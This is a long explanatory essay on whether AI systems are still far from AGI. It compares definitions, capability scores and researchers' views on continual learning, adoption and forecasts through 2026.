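# Whether AI Systems Are Still Far from AGI: Reliability, Generalisation, Learning on the Job and Productivity

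## What AGI means and how present systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive work. The term distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). For years only a small group of researchers used it, and much of their field thought them eccentric. The idea now drives enormous investment, and its meaning has shifted, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally believed that his company had reached AGI, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome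 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Other researchers still think it is decades away. They disagree partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they use the term differently.

Generality and level of performance are separate quantities, which explains some of the confusion about AGI. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) could do many tasks, but clumsily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI therefore arrived some years ago, once machines had language. Few others set the bar that low. Most definitions require generality at a human level, but they differ on which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison.

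### Three families of definition

The first family of definitions measures cognitive breadth by requiring a machine to match people on every ability in a list of human mental abilities. Geoffrey Hinton's version, which Todd quotes in *Do we already have AGI?*, is AI that equals or beats people at "nearly all of the cognitive things" they do. These definitions differ in which people they use for comparison. In 2023 DeepMind researchers proposed a scale on which "competent" AGI equals the median skilled adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms on each of ten faculties. The choice of comparison group affects the result, since a system could easily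 beat the median school-leaver at contract law but lose to the median contract lawyer.

Burnell and colleagues look only at what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how. Others think that accomplishment alone is too weak a standard. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall pigeons that learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, even photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. A test built for people may measure something else in a machine, because a person who passes it usually has a whole set of related abilities that a machine may lack. Burnell and colleagues recommend private and varied test items, which reduce this worry but don't remove it.

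Economic definitions judge AGI by the work a system can do in the labour market rather than by a list of abilities. OpenAI defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). This usefully ties AGI to something outside the laboratory, but Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, that it contains a value judgement about which work counts. Caring for a parent, for instance, may earn no wage. Much paid work is also physical, so a system could match people at every mental task and still not meet the definition. High revenue is not proof of AGI either. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone earns billions and is not generally intelligent. Meeting OpenAI's definition would require evidence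 of machines doing people's jobs, or at least large samples of the tasks in them. OpenAI has a test based on such tasks, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

The remaining family concerns learning. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skill on new tasks. By that definition, a high score on a much-practised task counts for little. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* illustrates the human standard with everyday examples, such as a person learning to drive in a few dozen hours or learning how to do a new job. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly argues in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. He says it would have read far less than people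 have and would learn much better.

A single machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a company releases a system called Clerk that does bookkeeping, programming, translation, legal drafting and customer service better than the people who now do them for a living, and suppose that jobs of this sort account for 60% of all wages. Clerk reached that level by practising on millions of worked examples of each job. It remembers nothing from one week to the next, and when a tax office introduces a new kind of form, it needs several thousand more examples before it can cope. Clerk is AGI on OpenAI's wording. It fails a breadth definition because it can't form new memories, which would be a grave impairment in an adult, however much he earned. It also fails Chollet's measure, because it needs a vast amount of practice to learn each skill. People on the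 two sides of the AGI dispute often disagree about whether a system this forgetful could do such jobs in the first place.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definition, a finer division than the one above. Only the family that looks at task performance alone supported the claim. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families did not, and the economic family was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight and may have aged. They do not affect his underlying point that the definitions measure different quantities, and that better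 evidence about one need not settle another.

### A breadth definition with numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in expressing breadth as a number. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and bodily movement, and draw ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

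| Domain | What the tasks test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
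| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The 30-point gain came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Scores in three domains did not change, and of these only memory storage was at zero. It covers ordinary tasks, such as recalling an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. Retrieval stayed at four because neither model earned any points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements made confidently. This was partly specific to OpenAI's models, because Khoja and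 Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, though still more than people do.

A total of 57 is less exact than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions with examples that anyone may use to grade a system by hand, and two careful graders can disagree. They acknowledge that weighting the ten domains equally is a choice, and their examples are all in English. They also warn that a high total can hide a crippling fault, since a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

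Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned that warning into arithmetic. He expresses each domain score s as a percentage and combines the ten with a generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, in which strong domains make up for weak ones. As p falls, the weak domains count for more. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. (He starts from a GPT-5 total of 58, a point above the sum in the table.) To avoid a result of zero, he replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number, so GPT-5's result at p = 0, which he gives as 16%, depends on the number he chose. Still, his emphasis on weak domains seems reasonable, because whether GPT-5 was "halfway to AGI"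 depends on how far mathematical ability can compensate for a lack of long-term memory.

The figure of 57 describes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and does not measure the present gap. In August 2026, a year and several model generations later, the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expects that the later GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, would score higher, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100 on every dimension. He also doubts that 100 would be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to turn into a test.

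### How a system is made and used

The zero for memory storage follows from the way developers build these systems, so the steps are worth taking in order.

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights, and its training begins with pretraining. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It minimises the average of −log P(next token | preceding text) over trillions of tokens. Good predictions require knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, grammar alone is not enough to reliably complete "the capital of Mongolia is". *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that the text used to train GPT-5.5,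 OpenAI's April 2026 model, came from the public web, licensed sources, users and human trainers, and that OpenAI disclosed few other details.

A pretrained model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers train it further. They first use examples of good answers and people's preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward strengthens what worked. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from training on verifiable rewards, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model writes out long chains of intermediate steps and switches between approaches as it works. A program can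 test software, but it cannot judge whether a letter to a grieving client is tactful or a ten-year investment plan is wise. One of the main disputes between optimists and sceptics is how far skill at checkable problems carries over to other tasks.

A model's weights stop changing at release, so nothing a user teaches it afterwards alters them. Khoja and Hiscott call released models "frozen". Conversations with users may be included in the training data for a successor, as they were for GPT-5.5, but the developer is then building a new model from pooled records, and the old one stays the same. Frozen models therefore lack continual learning, the lasting gain of knowledge and skill from experience after release without the loss of earlier abilities.

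The model instead has a context window, the limited stretch of text (and often images or sound) it can take in at once. Within that window it can pick up a house style from three sample letters, or use a programming library that did not exist during its training. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the weights, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. *Continual Learning* says that once the context overflows, "information simply disappears", and gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Developers work around the limit with larger windows and with retrieval systems that search stored documents and paste the relevant pieces into the window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts are costly and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated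 experience. Todd, writing about later models, estimated that their context covers about a week.

The last component is the harness, the software outside the model that supplies its tools, memory and context during a task and so turns it into an agent. The harness places the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in the context window. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the budget runs out. When the window fills up, the harness may compress the earlier steps into a summary, or prompt the model to write notes to a file and load them later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) advertises a model for this kind of use, "moving across tools until a task is finished".

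A harness can change a model's results substantially. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, compares the same models in seven harnesses. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 31.1% in its worst harness and 43.2% in its best, while Claude Opus 5.5 varied little, from 47.3% to 50.6%. A claim that a model "can" or "cannot" do a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

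### What "far" can mean

People who say that AGI is far off sometimes give a date. The essay title *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is one example, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Such dates depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In the expert forecasts that Aguilera Briones cites, the median year is 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The experts put 69 years between the two, although one would expect the second to follow fairly soon after the first.

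Others who say AI is far from AGI mean that many abilities are still missing, but even many missing abilities could be added quickly. Khoja and Hiscott examined seven domains in which GPT-5 lost points and judged that ordinary engineering would probably close six of the gaps. They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, about as large as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 on the Hendrycks scale at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast. He is a co-author of the scale, and a score of 95 on it would not show that machines could do most paid work. But he can coherently hold that the gaps are real and the wait will be short. It is equally possible for only one ability to be missing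 and the wait to be long, as would happen if continual learning were the only gap and every attempt to close it failed for thirty years.

The third claim, about method, is that no amount of further scaling of present models will produce AGI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* calls the hope of scaling "forlorn" and names six problems that basic research must solve first, including hierarchical planning, data efficiency and reliability. It also says that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0 to 7 in on-the-spot reasoning, unless one rejects the tests. Even this essay gives no date for AGI, because progress in basic science is hard to predict. The missing idea might come next year, from people already working on it. And someone who thinks the present method will eventually produce AGI can still expect to wait decades,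 if it needs more computing power or data than anyone can supply sooner.

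## The argument that AGI is still far away

Most people who expect a long wait for AGI broadly argue that it requires abilities current systems lack, such as learning a job by doing it, and that more training of the present kind will not supply them soon. They see the weak economic effects so far as confirmation, because companies would already be using AI in place of staff on a large scale if the systems had these abilities.

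The argument also depends on nobody finding a different method soon, an assumption its proponents often leave out. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast and had been one of the argument's main advocates, abandoned it in 2026 over this point.

People who hold this view also disagree about which ability is missing. Continual learning is the most common answer, and many researchers consider its absence a big roadblock, if not the biggest, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel gave that answer, as did Andrej Karpathy in part. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton all think language models are the wrong kind of system. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor often appear on lists of sceptics but accept much less of the argument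 than the others.

| Holder | What is missing | Will more of the present training supply it? | What weak economic effects indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy (October 2025) | Continual learning, computer use, more intelligence | Not without about ten years of other improvements | Little, since even AGI might not change growth much |
| Patel (December 2025) | Learning on the job | No | Models lack essential abilities |
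| Marcus | Competence outside the training data | No | Not central to his case |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world, planning | No, the architecture is wrong | Not central to his case |
| Sutton | Learning from one's own experience | No, the method is wrong | Not central to his case |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Qualities beyond capability that make a system usable | They deny that AGI is a threshold | Adoption takes time |

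### Karpathy's decade

The best-known date comes from Karpathy's October 2025 interview with Patel. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had called 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy replied that it would be the decade of agents. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him comparing an agent to "an employee or an intern that you would hire". Karpathy said nobody yet gave such work to Claude or Codex because the models were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade. He also argued from his years working on self-driving cars that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes as much work as the one before.

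Patel's title for the interview turned Karpathy's forecast about agents into one about AGI, and Karpathy may not have meant the same thing by the two. He defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought that a decade was an eternity to wait for useful agents but a less surprising estimate for full AGI, and suggested that Karpathy's agent might have to be an AGI to qualify. That is probably the best reading, because an agent that could replace any employee at a desk would come close to meeting Karpathy's definition, at least for work done on a computer. An agent that could only write software would not, and Willison pointed out that good coding agents already existed.

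By Zvi's account, Karpathy chose a decade because it felt right after about 15 years' experience of predictions in the field, rather than deriving the figure from a model. Part of his pessimism came from building nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. He had written his own version of a standard component, and the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He also criticised reinforcement learning for rewarding an entire attempt based on its final answer, whereas a person would work out which steps had helped. Zvi objected that Karpathy was assuming progress at roughly its past rate, even though investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research.

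Karpathy called his own timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025). Yet he expected AGI to blend into the usual economic growth of about 2% a year rather than transform the economy. If he is right about that, weak growth is not evidence that AGI is distant, because growth would be much the same either way.

Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. Early in 2026 he said that agents had barely worked before December 2025 but had since become reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He had described a video-analysis dashboard to an agent in plain English, and it had built the dashboard in 30 minutes. Three months earlier the job would have taken him a weekend. He still saw faults, The Decoder reports. The models made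 wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, did not ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. People still had to supply direction, judgement and taste.

These later statements are about programming and do not include a new date for AGI. Programs are also easy to check, so progress in writing them may not carry over to the rest of an employee's job. But Karpathy has dropped the view of coding agents he gave in the October interview. Buntz (2026) reported in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* that he joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He presumably thinks the models are good enough to help with that work, though he now also has a commercial interest in their success.

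### Patel on learning at work

Patel (2025) made the more detailed case and attached dates to it. By June 2025 he had spent more than 100 hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. He had them rewrite transcripts, pick out clips to post and help draft essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks that ought to suit the models, but he rated the models' work five out of ten. The low score troubled him less than the lack of improvement. A human editor notices small things, learns what the audience likes and improves over months, but a user who wants better work from a model can only rewrite its instructions.

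He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one only written notes to play from. A model began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost that improvement when the session ended. He concluded that if progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

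Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2028 an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He would take the same bet that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel and his preferences as well as a human editor would.

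He restated the position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He now defined AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, and expected it within "the next decade or two". He thought a laboratory would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years. He also argued that laboratories would not be paying to build in skills one at a time if their models were about to learn for themselves.

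*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives his clearest reason for doubting that more training would close the gap. He argued that training on verifiable rewards works well only when a task is checkable and "grindable", meaning that developers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand identical copies of a software project, but they cannot all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. He thought this helped to explain why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code. Developers can build replicas of websites, but they cannot replay an election campaign, a court case or the founding of a company, whose outcomes may take years to appear, so a system has to learn such things from a few untidy experiences, as people do.

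Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that the difference between human and AI learning was one of degree. He suggested that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples for each improvement, but he thought it was improving at both. He also doubted that learning on the job was what held AI back in most work. At the time, agents failed to match programmers who had three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn much on the job. The reply is stronger against Patel's argument as it applies to short tasks than against his example of the editor, who becomes valuable over six months.

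Patel expected AGI to have large effects even if it took a long time to arrive. Copies of one model could do different jobs and merge what they learned, which human workers cannot do, so a single system might in effect learn every job in the economy. In June he wrote that such a system might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. By December he expected more gradual progress, with rival laboratories copying each early version, but he still predicted enormous effects. He also thought AGI was much more likely to arrive before 2030 than in any later year, because training compute could not keep growing at its present rate.

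Patel also accepted the economic premise, and he rejected the idea that slow adoption explained weak sales outside programming. In the same essay he predicted that by 2030 AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, models would be much better at continual learning, and he would be saying that AGI needed something else. He admitted that this was moving the goalposts but thought it justified, since models had reached earlier milestones without being able to do most jobs. This defence is reasonable as long as he doesn't control the test. If sceptics can require a new ability whenever a model acquires the last one, no progress will ever count against them. Patel avoids this problem by judging AI on jobs and revenue, because a machine that did 95% of knowledge work would refute him whatever abilities it appeared to lack.

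### Marcus, LeCun and Sutton on the wrong kind of system

Adding memory to a language model would not satisfy Marcus, LeCun or Sutton. They have different reasons, and they would build different systems instead.

Marcus argues that language models imitate intelligence and that people are too easily fooled. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called them "deeply flawed imitators", according to R&D World. He said the models often fail when a case differs enough from their training data, a weakness he had described in neural networks in 1998. His examples included models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three. In the article that recalled the photograph-sorting pigeons, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro conclude more generally that a statistical approximation of intelligent behaviour is not general intelligence. Marcus favours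 hybrid systems with distinct parts because he thinks the human mind has them too. He most admires AlphaFold 3, an AI that only predicts the structure of biological molecules, and he suggests that AGI may not be the right goal for now.

Marcus also said in the keynote that scaling had begun to fade, citing the disappointing reception of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The talk appeared online only in March 2026, but it was about the previous year's models. Progress in mathematics during 2026 makes his claim about scaling harder to defend. It is weaker evidence against his point about unfamiliar cases, since mathematics offers developers unlimited problems with checkable answers. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks are very hard, such as writing a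 book of Pulitzer Prize standard, so he could win even if AI was by then doing a great deal of ordinary work.

LeCun rejects the architecture. In talks in 2023 he argued that producing an answer one token at a time makes long answers unreliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

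(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, an answer of a thousand tokens would be right about 37% of the time. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so the argument is weaker than it was in 2023.

LeCun separately argues that text carries too little information about the physical world, and he often adds that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will change. It would predict abstract features, such as where a car is heading, and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. It would then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In October 2024 he said that getting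 all this to work would take years, if not a decade. He has since left Meta to pursue the idea at his own company, and he has not softened his opinion of language models. His estimate is no later than Karpathy's, although he wants to replace the language models that Karpathy wants to improve.

Sutton criticises language models for learning from what people have written and never from the results of their own actions. In the autumn of 2025 he called them a "dead end". He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because before the current enthusiasm for AI nobody would have imagined any other kind. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever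 a system has learned will be an approximation that needs constant updating. If they are right, no amount of training before release would be enough. Yet Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia's summary. He also says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable", which makes him much more hopeful about continual learning than Patel was in 2025.

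Karpathy has a good reply to Sutton. Animals do not learn everything from their own experience, because evolution equips them with a great deal before birth. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate human writing instead. The result is less like an animal than what Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, calls a "ghost". Karpathy agrees that the ghosts should become more like animals over time, so he and Sutton disagree mainly about whether a pretrained language model is a useful place to start.

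Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that researchers often cite in favour of scaling, and he later praised Marcus for being the first to argue the limitations of language models. Marcus presents him as a convert, but Sutton's position has changed less than that suggests. The essay argued that general methods which exploit more computing power beat methods which build in human knowledge, and Sutton thinks that language models depend too heavily on human knowledge. He and Marcus agree that the present approach is wrong, but Marcus wants more built-in structure, while Sutton wants a system that learns as much as possible for itself.

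François Chollet also said on Patel's podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it had encouraged laboratories to stop publishing and had drawn attention away from everything except language models. The complaint still circulates, but he made it before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it is not about the systems of 2026.

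### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society, rather than as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They follow earlier studies of technology in distinguishing an invention from the products people make with it and from the slower process by which firms and institutions adopt those products. The effect on the economy depends on all of these stages, and a better model directly speeds up only some of them.

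On this view, the date of AGI matters much less than the other sceptics suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay called "AGI is not a milestone", whose subtitle denies that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. Narayanan told a conference in July 2026, "We're not AI skeptics", and their argument does not depend on the models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had warmed to their view because GPT-5 was a let-down might not have understood it.

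Their explanation of weak economic effects conflicts with Patel's. If adoption is slow for any powerful technology, modest productivity figures are to be expected whether AGI is two years away or thirty. Anyone who uses those figures as evidence that AGI is far away therefore has to show that slow adoption is not the cause.

In the same talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan also sets a limit on the framework. He considers it correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", which he says recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could cause. He takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In August 2026 he and Kapoor listed an essay reporting from two case studies that agents could not yet do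 open-ended AI research. The exception has since become more important, because most of those who shortened their forecasts in late 2026 gave as their reason that self-improvement was already under way.

### Who has changed their mind

Around the start of 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he recalls that opinion had begun to shift back before he could publish it. Even in July, however, he found the new evidence less decisive than it first looked, because models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks.

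Patel's reversal is the most instructive because he kept most of his argument. In November 2026 he announced that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, he writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). His bet on 2032 therefore no longer reflects his opinion. But he still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later in November, he says GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

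He gave up the assumption that nobody would soon find a better method. In December 2025 he had thought it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a machine with that ability. He now thinks that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models have become so good, because a researcher can often measure whether a change to a training method has worked. If so, models could make rapid progress in that one field and produce successors that learn as people do. He may be wrong about AI research. One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that most of the work is deciding what to measure, which is harder than improving results on a measure someone else has chosen.

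Some forecasters shortened their timelines for a related reason. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then brought forward his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, critics replied that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the published report, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. The estimate also covers only one company and clearly specified tasks, so it provides little direct evidence about the untidy work Patel had in mind in 2025.

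Some people who follow the evidence closely still think AGI is far away. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He expects progress to continue in the meantime, with AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. He puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think even the lower figure is high enough for governments to need a plan.

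## The argument that AGI is near or already here

Some people who disagree with the sceptics say that AGI already exists, which is a judgement about how to classify present systems. Others predict that it will exist within a few years. A person can believe either without the other. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI is here but expects rather little of it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, thinks AGI has not arrived but expects it soon and fears the consequences.

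### The claim that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026 *Nature* published an invited comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who between them cover philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. After a year of discussion they had concluded that current language models are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous quoted them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

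People judge whether others have general intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They look for breadth (ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each field). According to Johnson, who described the argument for the university, they do not require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every task, work the way a human mind does or surpass humans. No individual is perfect or can do everything, so no one would pass a test that required either.

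Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Another San Diego group found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any humans reach the third.

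Chen and colleagues answer several objections by comparing models with people. They argue that stating falsehoods does not disqualify models, because people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent. Lacking a body does not disqualify them either, because Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also complain that industry leaders expect perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of a person.

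Their answer on learning is the least convincing, because most sceptics do not ask for instant learning. Patel's video editor had six months to learn the channel, which an ordinary new employee could do. Chen and colleagues might correctly reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. But that person could not hold most jobs, so the reply does not help anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can replace workers.

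Agüera y Arcas reaches the same conclusion from the way models learn. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He tells Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. He admits that people are different, since some who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says the two kinds of ability are not cleanly separate in a language model. Goertzel, whose book helped introduce the term AGI, has tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and disagrees. He finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself.

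### The replies in Nature

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version in his newsletter. They accuse Chen and colleagues of reaching their conclusion by redefining AGI. They argue that the term originally described competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never supposed to be enough. They cite a 2007 paper in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

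The history partly supports them, since early researchers did care about novelty and flexibility. But Legg and Hutter described a scale of intelligence without marking a point on it as AGI, so their definition cannot settle whether a given model qualifies. Chen and colleagues could accept that definition and still say that a system qualifies if it copes with as many situations as an ordinary person. The two sides would then have to compare how models and people handle unfamiliar problems, which would be more useful than arguing over who gets to define AGI.

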